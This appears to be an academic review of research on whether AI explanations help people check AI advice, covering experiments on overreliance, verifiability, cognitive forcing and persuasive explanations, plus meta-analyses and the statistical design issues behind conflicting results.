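The NASA staff who used PaperTrail could open the evidence behind a claim with one click, but several felt they had no time to. Not checking can be a sensible choice. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer costs 50 cents. A check that always catches the error, and lets the person correct it, is then worth 10 cents on average:

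value of checking = chance of an error × loss from accepting it = 0.20 × 50 cents = 10 cents

A user who values the effort of checking at 15 cents does better to accept every answer without checking. She does better to check if an explanation reduces that effort to 5 cents' worth. An explanation that reduces it only to 12 cents' worth should not change her decision, however faithful it is.

### What it costs to check

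Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people make roughly this calculation, usually without noticing. They ran five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in about a fifth of the mazes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

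The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares across. In the largest mazes, people shown the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The path made no clear difference in the small mazes, or in the medium ones, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit.

This fits the idea that explanations help when they save a lot of work, since a small maze is easy to solve alone. But people rarely accepted wrong suggestions in the small mazes, so the path had few mistakes to prevent. The estimates are also too imprecise to establish whether the path helped more in the large mazes than in the medium ones. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the benefit was 1.74 in the large mazes (95% range 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in the medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08).

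There is better evidence that the explanation itself has to be easy to use. Another group, given the same path in words ("left, up, right, up…") beside the maze, accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people with no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference probably came from how hard it was to follow. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited this group later instead of assigning people to the two versions at random, which weakens the comparison. In a small exploratory test, they coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

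Raising the reward also made people more careful. In an experiment with 114 people, each correct maze earned 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. Money can't be the only reason people check, though, because the highlighted path also helped in the large mazes when there was no bonus.

Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore manipulated the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward. But in their study, the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error, which is not true of most explanations. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, a film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible.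 If a classifier judges the review positive, highlights on the praise may faithfully show why, but the reader can't tell that the verdict is wrong without reading the rest. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

When people can verify the answers, even a very bad model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that gets only 10% right but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. She accepts the right answers and classifies the remaining images herself:

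0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Her accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the explanations had merely persuaded her to accept everything, it would have fallen to 10%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did so without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but the studies differ in other ways. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involved forecasts, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which no explanation could confirm in advance. Fok and Weld also had to judge for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known.

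One view is that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, because someone who can confirm an answer doesn't need to know how the AI reached it. That seems right for accepting or rejecting one answer, but confirming that answer doesn't help anyone predict the model's next one.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Even an easy check doesn't help if people never make it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a study in which 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how closely its flavour matched. In a quarter of the photographs, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so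 suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. People could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues call these requirements cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses are meant to interrupt a doctor's snap judgement.

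| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions, out of 5 | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Complexity of the system, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The prompts significantly reduced overreliance on the AI in choosing an ingredient, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. From these averages, we estimate that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without a prompt and 67% with one. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from the cases where it was wrong. Prompts should therefore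 be more useful with a less accurate AI.

People found the system significantly more complex with the prompts. They also trusted it less and wanted to use it slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues still see a conflict between what works and what people like, partly because people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, the prompts helped people who don't enjoy demanding mental work nearly as much as those who do. The share of right ingredients rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such work and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was clearer only when people also had to choose the best replacement, a task on which only those who enjoy such work improved significantly.

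The researchers varied the prompts, but everyone who had the AI's help also saw its explanations, so we can't tell whether the prompts made people examine the explanations or just think about the meal.

### When an explanation persuades

An explanation can also make checking seem unnecessary. Suppose the person in the opening example reads a convincing explanation and lowers her estimate of the chance of an error from 20% to 5%. Checking now seems worth only 2.5 cents, so she won't do it, even though the explanation has cut the cost to 5 cents. If the model is still wrong 20% of the time, she loses an average of 10 cents per answer, the same as without an explanation, although a 5-cent check would have prevented the loss.

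Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

Bansal and colleagues varied whether people saw explanations but not how persuasive the explanations were, so persuasion is only one interpretation of their result. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another, that people accepted wrong advice because the explanations did not save them enough work. In one of Bansal's tasks, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which they can easily do alone. Another task used questions from a law-school admission test, where following the explanation may have been about as hard as answering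 the question.

Both effects could occur in the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them how the input variables had affected each recommendation. This added transparency was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who saw the explanations also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it responsible for the decision, and these views were associated with more such mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

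The researchers again varied only whether people saw explanations. They measured trust and responsibility with questionnaires, so they had to infer the two opposing routes with a statistical model. People who already thought highly of AI might have both trusted it more and followed it more.

### Empty and false explanations

If any explanation persuades people, a worthless one might work as well as a good one. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 online participants who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most of them also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had supposedly influenced it.

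One group saw heat maps that came from the network itself and tended to mark the eyes, mouth and lines on the face. Another saw maps from a second network, which the researchers had trained to use misleading clues in the background. A third saw random blobs around the edge of the photograph. Everyone saw the same network's guesses, so only the quality of the explanation differed.

| Display | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed, out of 7 |
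|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | |
| Network's guess only | 8.4 | |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and map from the second network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Guess from a character called Pat | 8.0 | |

None of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy or how closely they followed the network. People rated even the random maps above the middle of the scale. When the network was presented as a teammate called Pat, with no information about how it worked, people's average error was the same as with the real maps.

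With about 83 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The results don't rule out that random maps moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the network's. It was also reasonable for participants to ignore a nonsensical map, because the network's guesses were equally good in every group. One participant wrote that it "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct". But a real map that marks the wall behind someone's head may reveal a network that will fail when the wall changes. The experiment shows that people may not react to such a warning, although its participants lost nothing by missing it.

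People also accept empty reasons from one another. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which uninformative explanations worked when little was at stake, but only informative ones worked when the stakes were higher. This suggests people accept empty reasons because they aren't paying attention, which fits the finding that a larger bonus made people more careful with mazes.

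### Detail and violated expectations

More detail doesn't always make an explanation more convincing. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Kizilcec, who varied how much people learned about a grading algorithm. Explaining the procedure tended to raise trust, but adding the specifics of the calculation lowered it. The drop in trust was related to whether the algorithm's output had violated people's expectations.

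A student who expected 90 and got 75 may think the grade is fair if she learns that the algorithm corrects for strict and lenient markers. The exact figures might show her that the correction lowered her grade by eight points, which gives her something definite to object to. She may understand the figures perfectly well, so this is different from information overload. Kizilcec experimentally varied the amount of detail, but the evidence for the role of expectations is correlational.

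The loss of trust could be justified if the calculation was unfair, or it could just be disappointment. Trust is also a poor guide to whether the detail was useful. In a study by Seo, Xiong and Lee, which Epstein and colleagues also describe, adding detail to a machine-learning warning about false news made people better at spotting false stories but reduced their stated trust. Kulesza and colleagues, by contrast, studied music recommendations and found that trust was high when explanations were both accurate and complete. So there doesn't seem to be one ideal amount of detail.

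Epstein and colleagues asked 1,473 Americans how likely they were to share 20 news stories, half of them false. Warning labels on the false stories made people more selective about what they would share. There was some evidence that explaining how the labels worked strengthened this effect, but it did not raise trust in the labels. Every label was correct, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would make people believe a wrong label.

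### Do experts check more?

People need some knowledge to check an explanation. Fok and Weld point out that even a highlighted path through a maze is useful only to someone who knows what counts as a valid route. Experts should therefore find checking easier, and people who build models are presumably best placed to check a display of a model's workings.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, a tool that charted how each input variable affected its predictions, and a tutorial. They had planted errors in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, for example, they had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as someone might to fill in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. The researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and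 income, but only 4 of the 11 identified the problem. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing something suspicious, and some were reassured that the tool was publicly available and produced charts. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense, though less often among more experienced data scientists.

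People with long careers may differ from the others in other ways, so experience may not explain the difference between them. Still, technical training did not guarantee that people would read the display correctly or act on what they saw. The study included no laypeople, so it can't show whether data scientists did better than everyone else. The data scientists might also have checked more carefully if the model had been their own.

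### Letting people ask questions

An interactive display could make checking easier by letting people go straight to the point that bothers them. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, one tool let people change an applicant's details and see the new recommendation, while another found the smallest change that would reverse it. But people with these tools were much more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, especially if they used the tools through the GPT-4 chatbot.

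He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. They also think GPT-4's writing made the explanations more plausible. They tested neither idea, and Fok and Weld's argument suggests a third possibility. All the tools answered questions about the classifier, such as what it would recommend if the income were higher. None could show whether the applicant would repay, so users could not verify the recommendation however long they explored.

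Everyone who saw explanations in the experiment by He and colleagues used an interactive interface, either the dashboard or a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of explanations. Cheng and colleagues did separate them in the admissions experiment, where interaction helped people predict the algorithm but did not significantly change their trust. Two of the five successes that Fok and Weld found also used interactive explanations, both for multiple-choice questions. Interaction may therefore help people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones when it leads them to evidence about the answer, but this inference comes from comparing studies.

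### Warnings about a model's limits

Developers can also tell people where a model is weak. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each assessed 15 outputs from a skin-cancer classifier. The screen showed a melanoma score, a heat map, and a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled the classifier's training photographs.

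Before participants began, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident outputs, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could change the output a lot. Ventura and colleagues then compared people's ratings with the classifier's performance.

Only this disclosure reliably affected how closely people's ratings matched performance, and only when they rated individual outputs, not when they answered a general trust questionnaire. The set of 15 outputs people saw explained much more of the variation than what they had learned beforehand. The disclosure's effect is not necessarily an improvement, since a warning can make people doubt good outputs as well as bad ones. The researchers asked only for ratings, so we don't know whether anyone would have acted differently.

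People's ratings did not come closer to the classifier's performance as they saw more outputs. This is not surprising, because they never learned which outputs were right.

The disclosure gave people a reason to be careful in general, but not a way to tell which of the 15 outputs was unstable. In the flats experiments, the red warning appeared beside the unusual flat and removed the harm caused by showing the formula. Warnings about particular cases may work better than general ones, although none of these experiments compared the two.

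A score attached to each explanation is one way to give such a warning. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, developed scores for people who can't see the picture that a model is describing, such as blind users. In their example, someone asks what time of day a photograph shows. The model answers "noon", although the right answer is "afternoon", and explains that there is a clock on the building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The researchers calculate two scores:

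- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's details that another model confirms by looking at the picture. Here it is 0.50.
- Contrastiveness is the explanation's support for the chosen answer, divided by its total support for all the possible answers. The explanation strongly supports "noon" (0.98), but it also fits "afternoon" quite well (0.72) and "morning" hardly at all (0.01). The score is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57.

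Multiplying the two gives about 0.29, a sign that the user should be careful. In an experiment that varied whether people saw this combined score, seeing it raised their accuracy at judging whether the model was right by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the share of its wrong answers they believed by 15.4 points.

The score spares users almost all the work of checking because another model has done it, so the score is only as good as that model's checking. For GPT-4o's answers about photographs taken by blind people, the combined score was slightly lower on average for right answers than for wrong ones. That difference could be due to chance, but either way users would gain nothing by relying on the score there.

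### How often people question a chatbot

Participants in experiments usually know they are there to judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026) studied ordinary conversations with chatbots in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a claim or recommendation the user could have checked. If a chatbot gives an application deadline and cites an official notice, "Where does it say that?" counts as checking, and "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

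This does not measure how often people check, because someone who opens a link or looks up the deadline elsewhere may leave no trace in the conversation. Asking "Are you sure?" only puts the question to the same chatbot again. The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and who may not be typical.

About 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may be missing some sources that users saw on screen. Even so, many answers seem to sound well supported while leaving users to find the evidence themselves, which makes checking laborious.

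Biswas and Lin found that users were slightly more inclined to check than to challenge answers that expressed uncertainty. When users were looking for information, they were more inclined to challenge than to check answers with a visible reasoning trace. The study did not manipulate any of these features, so it can't show whether they caused the reactions. A hard question, for example, might make the model express uncertainty and also make the user doubt the answer.

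Users checked and challenged answers more in some conversations than in others. When Biswas and Lin accounted for these differences, the link between questioning one answer and questioning the next was much weaker. Most of the apparent persistence may therefore reflect the kind of user or task, and a single doubtful answer may do little to make people more careful afterwards.

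## Pooled results and how study design produces disagreement

Experiments on the same kind of display often reach opposite conclusions. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between them. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because studies that differ in sample size, comparison group or questionnaire can report different results even when the display works the same way in all of them.

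### How researchers combine studies

Studies measure their results on different scales, so researchers first convert each result into an effect size. When a study compares two groups, they usually use the standardised mean difference, d:

d = (average with the display − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. If people make 70% of their decisions correctly without a display and 73% with one, and the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.3.

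Suppose ten studies each test a display on 200 people and compare them with 200 people who don't see it. Five of the studies find an effect of 0.3 and the other five find −0.1, so the average is 0.1. Chance alone would make the results differ a little, with a variance of about 2 ÷ 200 = 0.010. The actual variance of the ten results is 0.044, which leaves 0.034 that chance doesn't explain. I² is the unexplained share of the variation:

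I² = 0.034 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 77%

A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, here with a variance of 0.034. It gives each study this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (variance due to chance + variance of the true effects)

Large studies still count for more, but by less than they would if every study had the same true effect. A study with 200 people per group gets about 1.7 times the weight of one with 50, rather than four times.

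In this example, the 95% range for the average effect is −0.03 to 0.23. The prediction interval, the range where we expect the true effect in another similar study to fall, is much wider, at −0.35 to 0.55. The display might therefore help a little on average but still do harm in another setting.

I² is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies rather than from chance. If the ten studies had only 20 people per group and the true effects varied just as much, I² would be about 25%, because chance would cause far more of the variation. A low I² may therefore only mean that the studies were too small to show how much their true effects differed.

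### Pooled evidence on trust

The largest meta-analysis on trust, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), combines 90 studies and reports a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. Its results table gives 0.196, with a 95% range of 0.174 to 0.218 and a test statistic of 17.13. The text gives 0.194, with a range of 0.174 to 0.210 and a test statistic of 7.68. The table's figures are consistent with each other, but the text's can't all be right, because a statistic of 7.68 would imply a range of about 0.14 to 0.24.

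The discrepancy barely changes the correlation, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust either way. This is described as moderate in the paper's abstract but weak in its results section. Results also varied a lot between studies (I² = 78%). From the published variance, we estimate a prediction interval of about 0.01 to 0.37, so the true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and fairly substantial in others.

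It is harder to tell what the 90 studies correlated. Atf and Lewis say they excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics, but also that 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation, and that 17 focused on data governance and ethics. Interview studies don't normally produce correlations, and data governance studies may not show anyone an explanation. Atf and Lewis do not explain how they got effect sizes from such studies.

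Some of the correlations probably came from questionnaires in which the same people rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. I infer this because Atf and Lewis looked for statistics such as composite reliability, which measures how well a questionnaire's items fit together. Someone who likes a product may rate everything about it highly, including its explanations, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust. A developer therefore can't use the pooled figure to predict how much trust would change if she added a display. Atf and Lewis also focused on systems other than generative AI, so their result may not apply to chatbots.

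### Surveys and experiments give different answers

*Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) also shows how much the type of study matters. It describes a searchable collection of findings that language models extracted from published papers. A 2026 revision contains 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. More of these findings concern the effect of transparency on trust than any other effect, with 121 findings from 116 papers.

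| Type of study | More trust | No effect | Less trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 2 | 7 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Trust rose in 91% of the findings from uncontrolled studies but in 57% of those from controlled experiments. Chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand if the findings were independent, but they are not quite independent because one paper can supply several.

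People's general opinion of a product could explain the gap, since in an uncontrolled survey it affects their ratings of both transparency and trust. An experiment randomly assigns who sees the display, so people who like the product are about equally common in both groups. But the uncontrolled studies may also have included more people or examined different systems. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that their counts do not estimate an effect or explain the difference, and that experts still need to check the extracted findings.

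Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 user studies. Among the papers that compared explanations with no explanation or with random ones, eight found that explanations raised trust and six could not confirm it. The split is the same in the atlas, though the two collections may share some experiments. In one of the six, on self-driving cars, explanations raised trust in a simulation but not when people watched footage of real driving.

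### Pooled evidence on decisions

The evidence on decisions is easier to interpret because the studies share an objective measure, the percentage of decisions that people got right. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles, and a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues combined nine. Both made two comparisons, which the table shows with 95% ranges in brackets. The two analyses share some articles, so they are not independent.

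| Comparison | Meta-analysis | People | Average effect (d) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 5,083 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| | Haag | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI advice with explanations, against the advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 999 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| | Haag | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

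In Haag's analysis, advice with an explanation raises people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points. Almost all of that gain comes from the advice, and the explanation adds less than 1 point.

Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had no effect beyond that of the advice itself, while Haag found a small but statistically significant one. Their estimates are nearly identical, but Haag had more data, which narrowed the confidence interval enough to exclude zero.

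The prediction intervals that Schemmer and colleagues calculated are much wider than the ranges in the table. The interval for adding explanations to advice runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new study could find considerable harm or benefit. The largest benefit in their sample came from a study of diabetes, and the greatest harm came from a study by Alufaisan and colleagues that gave people rules meant to explain the AI's forecasts.

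Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its methods distorted the result. The most common problem was that researchers did not say how they had assigned people to groups or check that the groups were similar at the start. Others excluded more than a tenth of their participants from the analysis.

| Risk of bias | Average effect of adding explanations (d) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
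| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

These differences were statistically significant overall (p = .02). Without the high-risk studies, the average effect of explanations fell to 0.07, with a range of −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. Haag also rated a study as low-risk if its only problem was that the researchers had not published a plan in advance, so researchers in a low-risk study could still have chosen a favourable analysis.

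The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .49). The average effect was 0.11 for explanations based on input variables, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for explanations of what would have changed the output. The ranges for the last two were wide, so a moderate advantage for one type remains possible. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy or the validity of its explanations mattered, because most studies either did not report the relevant measures or varied too little on them.

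### A harder standard

In a meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with an AI's help did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but explanations made no clear difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that only ten of them told participants the right answer after each case. Most participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (range −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above (−0.18 to 0.48).

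Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback. This is plausible, but the favourable result comes from 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and its range includes zero. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues varied both explanations and feedback at random, and the added benefit of the charts for accuracy could have been due to chance.

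### Predicting the model

None of these four meta-analyses covers how well people predict the model's output. Haag excluded 15 reports on this to keep the remaining studies comparable. Schemmer et al. and Vaccaro et al. pooled performance on the task itself. Atf and Lewis define trust partly in terms of predictability but did not pool people's accuracy at predicting a system.

The 15 reports may contain enough experiments for a meta-analysis of prediction. Researchers would need to analyse forward and counterfactual simulations separately, and to separate tests in which the display could reveal the answer from those in which it could not.

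### The same effect can look like success or failure

A study's power is its chance of getting a statistically significant result (usually p below .05) when there is a real effect. The table shows how power depends on the number of people if the true effect is d = 0.3.

| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest effect that counts as significant | Average effect among significant results |
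|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 250 | 92% | 0.18 | 0.31 |

A study would detect this effect about one time in four with 40 people per group, and about nine times in ten with 250. The admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues had about 40 people for each display and found no significant change in trust. The original flats experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 250 and found that the short visible formula raised confidence by 0.23 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.23 in both, an experiment of the larger size would detect it about 73% of the time, and one of the smaller size about 17% of the time.

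Counting successes and failures can therefore mislead. Fourteen experiments with 100 people per group and a true effect of 0.3 would produce, on average, eight significant results and six failures, the same split as in the survey by Rong and colleagues. The split alone is therefore no evidence that the 14 papers found different effects, though it doesn't prove that they found the same one.

The last column of the table shows what happens if researchers or journals publish only significant results. With 40 people per group, an effect has to look larger than it is to count as significant, so the published average would be nearly twice the true effect. If the display had no effect, about one study in 40 would still find a significant benefit by chance, and that study might be the only one published.

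Researchers look for this problem by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. Haag found no such pattern, and Atf and Lewis saw none in their plot. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the check can miss selection that affects studies of all sizes.

### What researchers compare the display with

The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion, even with unlimited data. Suppose people get 60% of decisions right on their own, 74% with an AI's advice, and 75% with advice and an explanation, while the AI alone gets 80% right.

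A researcher who compares explained advice with no AI will report a gain of 15 points. Another, who gives both groups the advice but only one the explanation, will report a gain of 1 point. A third, who uses Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, will report a loss of 5 points because the AI did better alone. All three results are correct, but only the second measures the effect of the explanation.

In some of the studies that Haag pooled, advice without an explanation still came with a score for the AI's confidence, and in others it did not. An explanation may seem to add less when people can already see how confident the AI is.

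Some researchers compare explanations only with one another. Rong and colleagues point out that one explanation will always come out best, even if people would have done just as well without any. They recommend including a group that gets no explanation. Another group that gets random explanations can show whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to having one.

### Repeated measures and several outcomes

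Some experiments show every version of a display to every participant, so each person serves as their own comparison. This removes much of the variation that comes from differences in how trusting or skilled people are. If scores on two versions have a correlation of 0.5, an experiment in which 40 people see both will detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about 46% of the time, compared with 26% for an experiment that splits 80 people into two equal groups.

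The disadvantage of showing each person every version is that people can compare them. Someone who has just read a detailed explanation may rate a bare answer lower than she would have otherwise. She may also guess what the researchers hope to find, or use what she learned from one version with the next. Haag left such experiments out of the analysis because of this learning, as did Schemmer and colleagues. The survey by Rong and colleagues includes a study of fairness in which explanations made a significant difference when the same people saw all the versions, but not when different people saw each one.

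Testing several outcomes creates another problem. If a display has no effect and a researcher makes k independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95^k

The first trait-chart study by Karny and colleagues made ten comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. The true chance was probably lower, because answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together, but it was well above 5%.

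A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This prevents many false alarms but makes real effects harder to find. With 40 people per group and a true effect of 0.3, correcting for ten comparisons cuts the chance of detecting it from 26% to about 7%. A small study that measures many things will therefore tend to produce false alarms or miss real effects, depending on whether the researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

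### A positive result from code review

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations raised both trust and agreement. In the experiment, 34 people who knew Python reviewed nine proposed changes to a public collection of code. The language model GPT-4o recommended whether to accept or reject each change.

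Each person saw three displays, in random order, with three changes for each. The simplest showed only the recommendation. The second added a list of comments on the code, averaging about 320 words. The third also highlighted parts of the code and let people open further explanations of how those parts had affected the recommendation.

| Display | Trust, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the AI's |
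|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Comments added | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Comments and highlighted explanations added | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People trusted the fullest display significantly more than the bare recommendation, after correction for the three comparisons between displays. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, far larger than the effects on trust in the flats experiments. With 34 people, the estimate is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference (p < .001).

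Several features of the design could have enlarged the effect. Everyone saw all three displays, so the one with only a recommendation may have looked worse by comparison. Comparing only the first display that each person saw would avoid this, but would leave about 11 people per display.

Comments on the code are also most of what a reviewer wants from a code review tool. A tool that only outputs "reject" is less useful than one that points out a missing test, even to someone with no interest in how the AI works. People may therefore have trusted the tool more because it was more useful rather than because they understood the model better. Gao and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the explanations were faithful.

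A more serious limitation of the agreement results is that the AI's recommendation matched the project's real decision on all nine changes, so agreeing with the AI was always the right answer. A display that persuaded people to accept every recommendation would have scored 100%. We can't tell from this experiment whether the comments helped people judge the recommendations or only made them more willing to follow them.

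The program that assigned the code changes to the displays also had an error that shuffled them unevenly, so some sets of changes appeared with a particular display more often than they should have. If the easiest sets appeared most often with the comments, that alone would have raised agreement there. Gao and colleagues disclose the error and say they cannot rule out this explanation.

Gao and colleagues also hypothesize that detailed explanations raise trust but make people question the AI more, based on lower agreement with the fullest display than with comments alone. After correction, however, the two displays did not differ significantly in either trust (p = .28) or agreement (p = .06). For later work, they propose another experiment that includes wrong recommendations, which could show whether people who see more detail reject the right recommendations or the wrong ones.

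The researchers tested the trust questionnaire's seven items both together and separately. Four items gave significant results on their own. Three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests, those on confidence in the tool, its reliability, and whether it could do better than a novice. Agreement that the tool's outputs were "very predictable" did not differ significantly between displays (p = .24). The experiment is therefore evidence that adding comments and explanations can raise stated trust when people see several versions side by side, but not that it makes an AI feel more predictable.

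### Which disagreements need a psychological explanation

When one study finds a significant effect and another does not, it is tempting to look for a difference between the participants or the tasks. First we should check whether the two effects differ from each other by more than chance would produce. For two separate groups of people, the calculation is:

z = (first effect − second effect) ÷ √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

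The short visible formula raised stated trust by 0.23 standard deviations in the original flats experiment but by only 0.07 in the repeat with lower prices. With about 250 and 150 people per group, the standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) are about 0.09 and 0.12. Dividing the difference between the two results by its standard error gives a z of about 1.1, and a z above about 2 suggests a real difference. Two identical experiments would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so there is no need to explain why cheaper flats would make people less trusting.

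The red warning in the flats experiments is different. It cut the harm from showing the formula from 0.37 standard deviations to zero, a change with a z of about 2.6 if each group had about 200 people. The researchers assigned the warning at random and kept everything else the same, so its effect does need a psychological explanation.

Haag's results suggest that studies may disagree less about accuracy than the individual papers imply. Five of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice were outliers. Without them, I² fell from 50% to 15%, and the average effect was still small, at 0.10. Removing the most discrepant results always makes the others look more consistent, so 15% is probably too low. Still, most of these studies are compatible with a similar small effect.

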